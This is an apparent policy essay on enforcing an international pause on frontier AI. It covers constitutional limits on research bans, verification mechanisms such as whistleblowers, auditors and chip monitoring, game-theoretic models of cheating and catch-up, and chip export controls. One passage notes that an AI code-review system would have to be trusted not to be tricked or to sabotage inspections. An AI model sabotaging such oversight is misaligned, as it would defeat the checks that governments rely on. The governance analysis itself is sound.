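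Code is a harder case because people can read it and computers can run it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges agreed the program was speech but allowed the ban because it targeted what the program did. A government could defend a ban on releasing training code in the same way, and the argument is probably stronger for model weights, since people can't read an opinion or explanation in billions of numbers. To restrict teaching and advice, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which allowed Congress to ban training and expert advice for foreign terrorist groups, even about peaceful activities. But that ruling concerned help coordinated with such groups and left people free to speak independently, so it wouldn't justify stopping a professor from explaining a published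 method to her students.

She could also argue that the law is too vague. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and the words "significantly" and "dramatically" may not do that. A published list of examples, or a promise not to prosecute anyone who relied on an official answer, would make the law easier to defend.

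Even without a constitutional argument, a researcher could usually ask a court to overturn an official's decision as arbitrary or beyond the agency's legal powers. Congress can block much of this review, as it has for export controls. It could also offer a better remedy, like the one inventors have. When the patent office orders an inventor to keep an invention secret for national security, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for the loss. Thousands of these orders are in force. Under a pause, compensation for a valuable algorithm would be expensive, but it would give researchers a reason to report discoveries they might otherwise hide.

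A treaty wouldn't remove these limits. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't authorise the government to violate the Constitution. Scher and colleagues want every party to stop its people from publishing banned research. If an American court struck down that part of the law, the United States would violate the agreement unless the other parties had accepted an exception. She could then legally publish her paper in California, and researchers in every other country could read it the same day.

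## Detecting research done without permission

A deciding body can refuse permission for a project, but it can't enforce the refusal if nobody notices the project going ahead. If the researcher with the new optimiser neither asks about Article VIII nor publishes, the Research Controls division may never learn about her work. Many researchers would obey the law anyway, so the rule would still do some good. But each government also has to believe that the others are obeying, and it has little reason to believe this if it can't detect violations.

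Scher studies how governments could check compliance with limits on research and considers three kinds of violator. One is a government running a secret project with its own data centres and good security. Another is an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is very good at AI and generally obeys the law. The last is an academic or small group with few resources, who may break the rules out of conviction and would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach. Inspectors know where to find the company, but the hard part of detecting a secret state project is learning that it exists.

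### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews | Mostly ready, but lie detection is unreliable |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Mixed |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what people use models for | Mostly needs more research |
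| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Protecting the weights of models that can do AI research | Company security probably couldn't stop a well-resourced state |

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the best ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, Scher favours automated reviews of code and of how people use models. Scher also gives a high rating to checking whether training runs on monitored chips use new methods. This check could stop anyone from using a secret laboratory's discoveries on the largest machines, though it couldn't find the laboratory itself. These rankings are informal judgements of benefits and drawbacks, since no government has tried to enforce a ban on AI research.

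**Whistleblowers** need a safe way to report and protection afterwards. Article X of the MIRI draft covers employees, officials, suppliers and their families, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting violations, and requires parties to offer asylum. Asylum matters because the government a whistleblower exposes may be the one that is supposed to protect her. Scher also suggests rewards. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft includes no rewards, and Scher and colleagues worry that people might see them as payments to citizens for betraying their countries.

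**Resident auditors** work full-time inside an organisation. The American nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Under Article IX, the United States and China would provide auditors for selected organisations, such as former AI developers and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. An American company would probably object to a Chinese auditor. Scher's milder alternative would require organisations to keep records and hand over a selection on request, but this gives weaker evidence.

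Registering research plans would mainly prevent accidental violations. Researchers at high-risk organisations would describe their work before starting, and the authorities would flag anything likely to be restricted. Anyone who skipped registration would also find it harder to claim an honest mistake. But research results are hard to predict. An interpretability researcher could register an honest plan and still discover a cheaper way to train models, so Scher also proposes a review before publication.

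In an automated code review, an AI system reads an organisation's code and experiment logs and reports only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Human inspectors wouldn't need to see the rest, which might reassure the Brazilian hospital group about its trade secrets. But inspectors would need proof that the review covered all the relevant code. They would also have to trust that the system is competent, hard to trick and unlikely to sabotage the process. Existing tools of this kind mostly look for bugs and security flaws.

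Many of the tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready either. Scher and Thiergart concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research and development. They add that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology by visiting a data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras. A pause that began soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors and interviews, and governments would have to accept more intrusion than they might need to after a few years of research.

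### The limit of sixteen H100s

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of sixteen H100s for unmonitored clusters partly to fit the draft's limits on training. The time that a cluster of this size needs for a training run is

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

The draft gives an H100's peak speed as 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the chips achieve half of that, a run of 10²² FLOP takes

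10²² / (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 15 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about four years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, about a week and two years, because they assume a less precise number format in which the chips work twice as fast.

An unmonitored cluster can therefore reach the level at which a run needs approval, but it would take years to reach the cap. After one year of threefold algorithmic progress, the same cluster could do in about 16 months what would take it four years today. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit could be lowered to eight H100s.

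A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Article V gives each state 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but according to an appendix to the draft, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to last two years.

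In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to become unworkable first as violations require less computation. Satellites reliably find only facilities above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and small facilities look like ordinary buildings. But if governments track all new chips from the factory, they only need to search for chips made before the agreement began.

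### How much research a small cluster allows

Sixteen chips are too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but they may be enough to find a better training method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the hardware and total computation used in the research that introduced each one. Scher's figure, that about half of these innovations could have been developed on eight H100s (half the MIRI draft's limit), comes from this list. The transformer's developers trained all their models on a machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

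Developing some of the other innovations takes many chips for a short time. One method for spreading a model's training across chips took negligible computation to develop, but the developers tested it on hardware with about the capacity of 50 H100s. A limit on cluster size would have stopped that experiment, while a limit on total FLOP would have allowed it.

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his figures come from the papers that first described each innovation, so they leave out unpublished failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps at larger scale. The computation used in this kind of research has also been growing about 2.5x a year. If the trends continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s,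 which would be much easier to notice.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that scale matters. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it needed to perform equally well. At small scale, the improvements they tested made models less than 10 times more efficient in total, and they estimate that all the others added less than another factor of 10.

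Most of the remaining gain in their reconstruction comes from the switch to the transformer and from Chinchilla's new balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more as models grow. In their experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the older design to reach modest performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Their largest models had only about 29 million weights, so their figures for frontier scale are extrapolations.

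Researchers invented the transformer on very little hardware, but most of its benefit appeared on much larger machines. As long as the authorities control the large clusters, an unapproved group could therefore make an important discovery without being able to confirm or fully use it. This is a good reason to check large training runs for new methods.

It is less reassuring over several decades. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large machines because they kept getting larger machines. A lasting limit on computation might lead them to look for methods that work well in small runs. Barnett raises the same possibility. The historical record can't settle this, because leading AI laboratories have never had to work under such a limit.

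### How many researchers to watch

The authorities could also watch the people able to do the research. Scher and colleagues give several estimates of how many such people there are.

| Group | Approximate number |
| --- | --- |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
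| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is rough. Reports on six models named a total of 2,708 contributors, and Scher and colleagues raised that number to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier development. That is few enough to interview occasionally, but probably too many to follow closely.

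Article IX lets the technical body arrange interviews with people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could attend. The technical body could also track where these people work. Scher and colleagues point out that the agreement may leave many of them unemployed, and that paying them to do other work could help. Governments set up a centre in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work for a similar reason.

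Scher guesses that banning the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. The paper calls this figure speculative. Even at 1%, a field of tens of thousands of researchers would keep the equivalent of a few hundred.

All these numbers matter less if AI systems do the research. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but with sufficiently capable models it would need only chips. Software is easy to copy and harder to notice than people, and a project with fewer employees has fewer potential whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that checks on personnel could still work where hardware is hard to find, because a project spread over very many sites would involve many accomplices. This argument is less convincing if AI systems do most of the work.

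When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought it wasn't obvious that using existing models could substantially advance AI research. That view is harder to defend after the 2026 experiment in which copies of Claude invented and tested training methods by themselves. The authorities would probably have to monitor how people use finished models, or allow chips to run only approved models. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people closely, but the people who give the models instructions would still lose some privacy.

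### Challenge inspections

Under Article X of the MIRI draft, a party with credible information about a suspicious site in another party's territory can request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council must approve the request by consensus. The host state then has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and during that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting state must accept the inspectors, who may share only information relevant to the agreement. Each party can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

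The MIRI draft borrows the idea of inspections on demand from the Chemical Weapons Convention but weakens it. Under the convention, any party can demand an inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No state has used this power. Under the draft, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites, although the suspicion between them is the main reason to have inspections. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches instead. A judge would be harder for either government to control, but both would have to agree to the appointment.

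These inspections apply only to parties because a treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't accepted it. Article X requires access from "the nation in which the site is present", which could be read to include non-parties, but the rest of the procedure refers to the inspected "Party". The council may ask a non-party for information, but the state can ignore the request.

### Watching states outside the agreement

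There would be no inspectors in a non-party, so governments would depend on their own intelligence agencies. Parties promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other monitoring, and not to hide activities from them, but a non-party makes no such promise. The MIRI draft encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-parties but doesn't require them to. Scher and colleagues think an obligation is unnecessary, because any state that understood the danger would want to look anyway. But most states don't have the satellites or agents to do this well, and Article X doesn't require the United States or China to share what they learn about a non-party.

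Some of the evidence would be public. Research that the agreement bans may be legal in a non-party, so scientists there might publish it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and a technical body could do the same for AI. It could also test any model that a non-party sells or releases. An unexpected jump in ability would suggest that somebody had found a better method or used more computation, but researchers can't yet predict abilities well enough to treat this as proof. If a company in a non-party rented chips in a party's data centre, the usual monitoring would apply.

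Whistleblowers may be the best source of information from inside a closed project. Article X protects people who report activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, even if those activities don't violate the agreement, so it seems to cover a scientist from a non-party. Parties could give her and her family asylum once they left the country, but couldn't protect her before then.

Intelligence agencies also make mistakes, and inspectors can help to correct them. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British agencies believed the country had chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors there had found no stockpiles, and there turned out to be none. The two governments invaded anyway, but other governments had independent evidence to consult. If an agency made a similar mistake about a data centre in a non-party, the technical body could not send anyone inside to check.

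## Why a state would stay out, and how much time that leaves the others

Most countries could ignore a pause without endangering it, because they lack both the chips and the researchers to build a frontier model, but a few could defeat it within months. How long the parties have to respond depends on which state stays out and on the parties' lead over it when they stopped.

### Four kinds of non-participant

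The most dangerous state to stay out would be one with its own frontier AI developers, currently the United States or China. It already has the people, chips and models, so it could continue developing AI.

Other states have many AI chips but no frontier developer. The United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building very large data centres, is probably the clearest example. Such a state could rent its chips to a foreign developer, or take them over and try to build a model itself. In a post about states outside its proposed agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. It expects that many could be persuaded, since most depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both.

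A haven might start with few chips but welcome the firms and researchers that a pause had put out of work. So few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful could greatly help a new programme. A party could also cheat by quietly moving its own research to the haven. The MIRI draft's ban on helping with restricted research abroad is meant to prevent this, but a party would have to catch its citizens doing it. The MIRI team also wants parties to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to havens, as the American government already does for staff at some research offices. Democracies would find this awkward because they normally let people leave.

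The team thinks a haven with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage in computing power. A state with many chips that also took in researchers and imposed no rules on them would need much less time.

Finally, a territory might be willing to follow the agreement but unable to sign it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is in this situation because China claims it and few governments recognise it as a state.

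### Taiwan and its nuclear inspections

Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could adhere to the agreement the way it already adheres to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Taipei ratified the NPT in 1970. In October 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing, and Taiwan also left the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

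The inspections continued anyway. On 6 December 1971, Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA signed an agreement that lets the agency inspect nuclear material in Taiwan. According to a January 2014 White House message to Congress, Taiwan's political status prevents it from formally joining such treaties, but it has promised to keep to the NPT and the United States regards it as bound. The message came with a new nuclear cooperation agreement between two nominally unofficial offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart. The agreement bars Taiwan from having plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel. In 1998, Taiwan also accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection measures through an exchange of letters, according to *IAEA*, a page by Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission.

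So the legal form exists, and Beijing has tolerated it for decades. But not every treaty has a similar arrangement. Taiwan can't join the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Nuclear inspections alone also didn't stop Taiwan from working towards a nuclear weapon. It continued until 1988, when a senior scientist defected and the United States made it shut down a research reactor.

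An AI version would be harder to arrange. The IAEA is a neutral inspector, but the MIRI draft requires American and Chinese officials to approve each monitored training run in person. Taipei might well see Chinese government inspectors as a step towards Chinese rule. The draft's technical body could send its own staff instead, although Beijing would have a veto over who leads them. The United States also had more leverage in the nuclear case because it supplied Taiwan with nuclear material, whereas it buys AI chips from Taiwan.

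### Why a state would refuse

A state that stays out can free-ride, saving money while still getting the main benefit of a pause, a world without superintelligence, as long as everyone else keeps to the rules. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that monitoring non-parties is expensive, especially early on, when there are many of them and few parties to share the cost. Small countries have the most reason to hesitate to join because the cost is large relative to their economies.

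Companies would also push states to stay out. A developer in a state outside the agreement could undercut competitors that have to pay for inspections. It could also keep any profits it made by getting close to superintelligence, while everyone would suffer if it lost control of its AI. Companies in countries considering the agreement would then lobby against joining, so one state's refusal could lead to others.

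Some governments would refuse to join because they don't believe in the danger. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify halting, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But a government that wanted to keep developing could cite the 62% who gave a lower figure. A state that thinks the risk is small and the potential gains enormous might even try to finish development before anyone could stop it.

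A government might also stay out because it distrusts the founders. It could fully accept the argument about the danger and still not want the United States and China to inspect its data centres, read its training code and change the limits without its consent. India has refused to join the NPT for decades, objecting that the treaty lets five states keep weapons that it denies to everyone else. This kind of objection would be weaker against the MIRI draft, which holds the United States and China to the same limits as other parties, but only those two would start with a vote on the council.

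Fear of falling behind is probably the strongest motive for the leading powers, and it came up at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Countries were asked to sign a non-binding declaration of twenty principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Even so, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a milder text at the earlier summits.

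The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Several delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries wary of joint agreements. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) lists Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories, so American allies were willing to go ahead without the United States.

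The refusal of the United States and China to sign the summit declaration in February is a bad sign for a pause, which would ask for far more. But the summit was about how armies use AI, and a state can dislike a declaration without rejecting what it says. In November, Trump and Xi reportedly reached an agreement about human involvement in military decisions that is close to one of the declaration's principles. The two powers may prefer to deal with each other directly.

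### How far behind the nearest rival is

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. It is unclear how much longer anyone would then need to build superintelligence.

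Most newer measurements put Chinese AI models four to eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. In April 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

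The lag may be shorter by another comparison. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. At least some of those leading open models are Chinese. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though still behind the best American models.

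Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concludes that the gap in performance "has effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reports. By the Index's measure, Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March. This may be consistent with the other figures, because a small difference in score can still take months to make up.

Even when analysts all measure the lag in months, their estimates depend on the method they use. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score will usually fall between the scores of two American ones. An analyst who counts from the release of the weaker American model gets a longer lag than one who counts from the stronger. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's models and compare the curves. None of these methods can account for models that companies use internally and haven't released.

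### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A country that is six months behind could need more than six months to catch a leader that stopped, because some of its progress may come from copying and the leader would produce nothing new to copy. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this effect in a model of a leading country and a follower.

In the simple version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount *a* to its capability each month. It also picks up methods that the leader has already found, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month, so

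follower's monthly progress = *a* + *δG*

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks, there is less left to copy, and the follower slows down. If the gap at the moment of the halt is *G*₀, the follower draws level after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀ / *a*

Here *u* compares the follower's progress from copying with its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag was *G*₀ / (*a* + *δG*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

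catch-up time / lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

If a follower copies almost nothing, *u* is close to zero and the ratio is close to 1, so a six-month lag takes about six months to close. If *u* is 3.9, the ratio is about 2 and the same lag takes about 12 months. Copying then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress at the start. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as models improve and computing power grows, copying supplies 81%.

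Gan calculates the 81% as the amount of copying that would make the AI Futures Project's judgements of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time consistent. Nobody has measured it. If the catch-up time stayed at 12 months, the simple version would put copying at 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag. The 12-month catch-up time is therefore an assumption of the model, and evidence that Chinese developers do most of their own research would shorten the estimate.

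If copying matters this much, a leader could gain time by guarding its methods. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Plan A's policy of making research public would make those methods harder to guard.

### Why the response window shrinks

The catch-up time matters even if both countries join, because one of them could secretly resume development or leave. The other must notice and restart its own programme before it falls behind:

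time to detect + time to restart < catch-up time

In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause because companies still buy chips to serve their customers. Extra chips bring diminishing returns to research, so research capacity doubles once a year. A secret project that starts a year into the pause would have twice the research capacity of one that started on the first day, even if neither country's AI models had changed. It would catch up in 8.61 months instead of 12. A detection system that takes ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

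A shorter window requires better monitoring, which costs money. Gan asks when that cost becomes too high for a voluntary agreement, using made-up values for what each outcome is worth to a government:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
| --- | --- |
| It advances and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

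If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race, worth 1.0 each. Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance of catching it within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

*m* ≥ *ξ* / *w*, where *ξ* = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

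| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Would both countries pay for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost the participating states more than the pause is worth to them.

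If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice as much of it, and a window of about 3.4 months is enough. Cooperation then lasts at least until month 31.8. The calculation stops there because only 4.2 months remain of the 36-month pause in Gan's example, which is too short for a country that cheats to catch up before the leader restarts anyway. If monitoring costs twice as much, the required window is 13.8 months, and the agreement can't work even on the first day.

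Other assumptions also change the date a lot. The limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if either a country needs two months to restart its programme or computing power doubles every three months. An agreement that commits both countries to the same safety research, and checks that they do it, could last until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more.

Gan stresses that these numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates of how long a treaty would last. There is no evidence for how much governments value survival or being in control. The more useful result is that the time to respond can shrink while the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

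### What the model leaves governments to worry about

In the example, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating on the first day would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time. This is enough in the model because a government compares the gamble of cheating with the safe value of cooperating. But a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 50% would take an *m* of ln 2/12, or about 0.058, which is slightly more than either country would accept. Governments that feared extinction would presumably accept much more, but then the values in the example would also have to change.

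A smaller gap makes the problem worse. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. It would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement would be possible at the original cost, but one could begin at half that cost. If the two countries were equal in capability and computing power, any secret progress would put the cheat ahead at once. An agreement between them would depend on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If it must be a year's worth of full-speed progress, cooperation could last until month 12.4.

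Beliefs about the danger also change the result, and greater fear doesn't always make cooperation easier. Gan's main scenario gives unrestrained development by the leader alone a 75% chance of catastrophe. When Gan uses that scenario's risks in the game, racing looks so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching someone cheating. Its threat to restart isn't believable until month 6.1, when safety research done during the pause has made a race less dangerous. Cooperation then works only until month 10.4. If the 75% is cut to 25%, the threat is believable from the beginning, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1. So a country could join in good faith, become less worried about AI, and decide that the monitoring is no longer worthwhile.

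Plan A would freeze capability for five years, from 2035 to 2040, which is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would help, but not enough, because the same equations would still reach their limit about three years into a five-year pause. Plan A's prospects may be even worse than this comparison suggests, because a shared ceiling on capability would probably leave the United States and China close to equal by 2035.

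Computing power that doubled every six months for five years would grow about a thousandfold. If the two governments limited chip production during the pause, the window would shrink more slowly, and if total computing power stopped growing, nothing in the model would make the window shrink. Plan A's threat to destroy a cheat's computing capacity is also a much stronger response than restarting research. The countries in Gan's model decide at a single review, whereas real governments could renegotiate, tighten inspections or restart early. An agreement meant to last for years would need those options written into it.

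### Would a pause hand the lead to a rival?

The usual objection to a pause is that the country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. The Washington Free Beacon writes that "unilateral disarmament does not work" and doubts that a treaty would help, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT. It credits American protection with keeping most allies from building their own. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that each side would have to slow down without being able to confirm that the other had.

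The objection is strongest against a purely national pause, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, because China could continue developing AI during negotiations. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which would bind both the United States and China and keep AI chips from countries that don't join.

Even a country that pauses alone might not lose its lead immediately. In Gan's simulation, a full-speed race between two countries has an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance falls to 29%, and if the follower pauses too, it falls to 27%. But these figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, for instance by using its AI for defence. If the follower's development remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 94% when the leader pauses and 99% in a race.

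The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. If the follower is racing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down just as the models become most dangerous and the follower catches up. This supports one part of the lost-lead argument, that a badly timed national rule could be worse than none. It doesn't rule out a short, early pause by a country with a clear lead.

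MIRI's more fundamental reply is that the lead isn't worth having, because if nobody can control superintelligence, the winner of the race dies with everyone else. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers could keep control. A government that thinks its own developers probably would has good reason to fear losing the lead, and estimates of catch-up times won't reassure it for long. If it expects them to lose control, it still has reason to fear a rival that continues alone, but winning the race wouldn't protect it.

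The Australian article proposes restraints that would benefit each country whatever the others did, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal force and setting up crisis channels between the major powers. These need less trust and would be much easier to agree on, but they wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. The article also says that nobody can inspect a model the way they would a reactor, which is fair for small experiments but less so for large training runs.

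The nuclear record is a harder problem for MIRI than the Free Beacon's article suggests. Scher and colleagues agree that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, which has 191 parties and is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down. The world has survived those four exceptions, but by MIRI's reasoning it might not survive one country building superintelligence, so an agreement as successful as the NPT could still fail.

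## Inducements to join and trade restrictions on those who do not

Since one country could defeat a pause, the participating countries need to keep the number of outsiders small and keep AI chips away from any that remain. Article VI of the MIRI draft is meant to do both with the same rules. Generally, only parties can buy AI chips, so a government that wants chips has a reason to join.

### What parties may sell, and to whom

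Under Article VI, nobody in a party state may sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, unless the draft's technical body authorises and tracks the sale. The chance of approval depends on the product and the buyer.

| Product | Buyer in a party | Buyer in a non-party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | Presumed approved | Presumed denied |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Presumed denied |
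| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation |
| Remote use of monitored chips | Allowed within the training limits | Allowed within the training limits, unless parties cut it off |

Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. They worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The equipment rule also covers sales within a country, so China could stop an American toolmaker from supplying an American factory, and the United States could likewise block sales between Chinese firms. The council may also cap the parties' yearly output of AI chips, and any factory the technical body can't monitor must stop production.

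The rule on other advanced chips could hurt a non-party more than the rule on AI chips, because the other chips also go into phones and laptops. But Article VI leaves unclear whether a finished phone counts as a chip, and the answer would greatly affect how much a state loses by staying out.

A company in a country outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips over the internet. Scher and colleagues accept this because inspectors would be watching the chips, though they mention that parties could cut off rentals and even access to finished models. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in its post on outsiders, instead lists loss of access to monitored chips among the penalties for not joining. Rentals reduce the pressure to join, but they also give outsiders less reason to smuggle chips or build their own. Parties could perhaps allow rentals at first and end them for any country that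 started collecting unmonitored chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a more gradual approach, in which each approved buyer gets a quota of chips. An international body would also keep a register of the inputs that chip factories depend on, such as lasers, specialised gases and the patterned plates used to print circuits, and anyone who diverted them could lose future supplies. A cooperative state that stayed out but received a small quota would have less reason to join than under Article VI, but it would have that quota to lose.

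### Why the supply of chips gives these rules force

A few companies control each step in making an AI chip, from Nvidia's designs to ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

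TSMC's share of the world market for contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover sales of all kinds of chips, including cheap ones, so they understate TSMC's share of the AI chip market.

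Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing power it tracks, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

An embargo would therefore need only a handful of governments to cooperate. But most of them, including the Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese, wouldn't have a vote on the council that decides who may buy the machines. They could reasonably ask for one in return for their help, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with such leverage might get seats.

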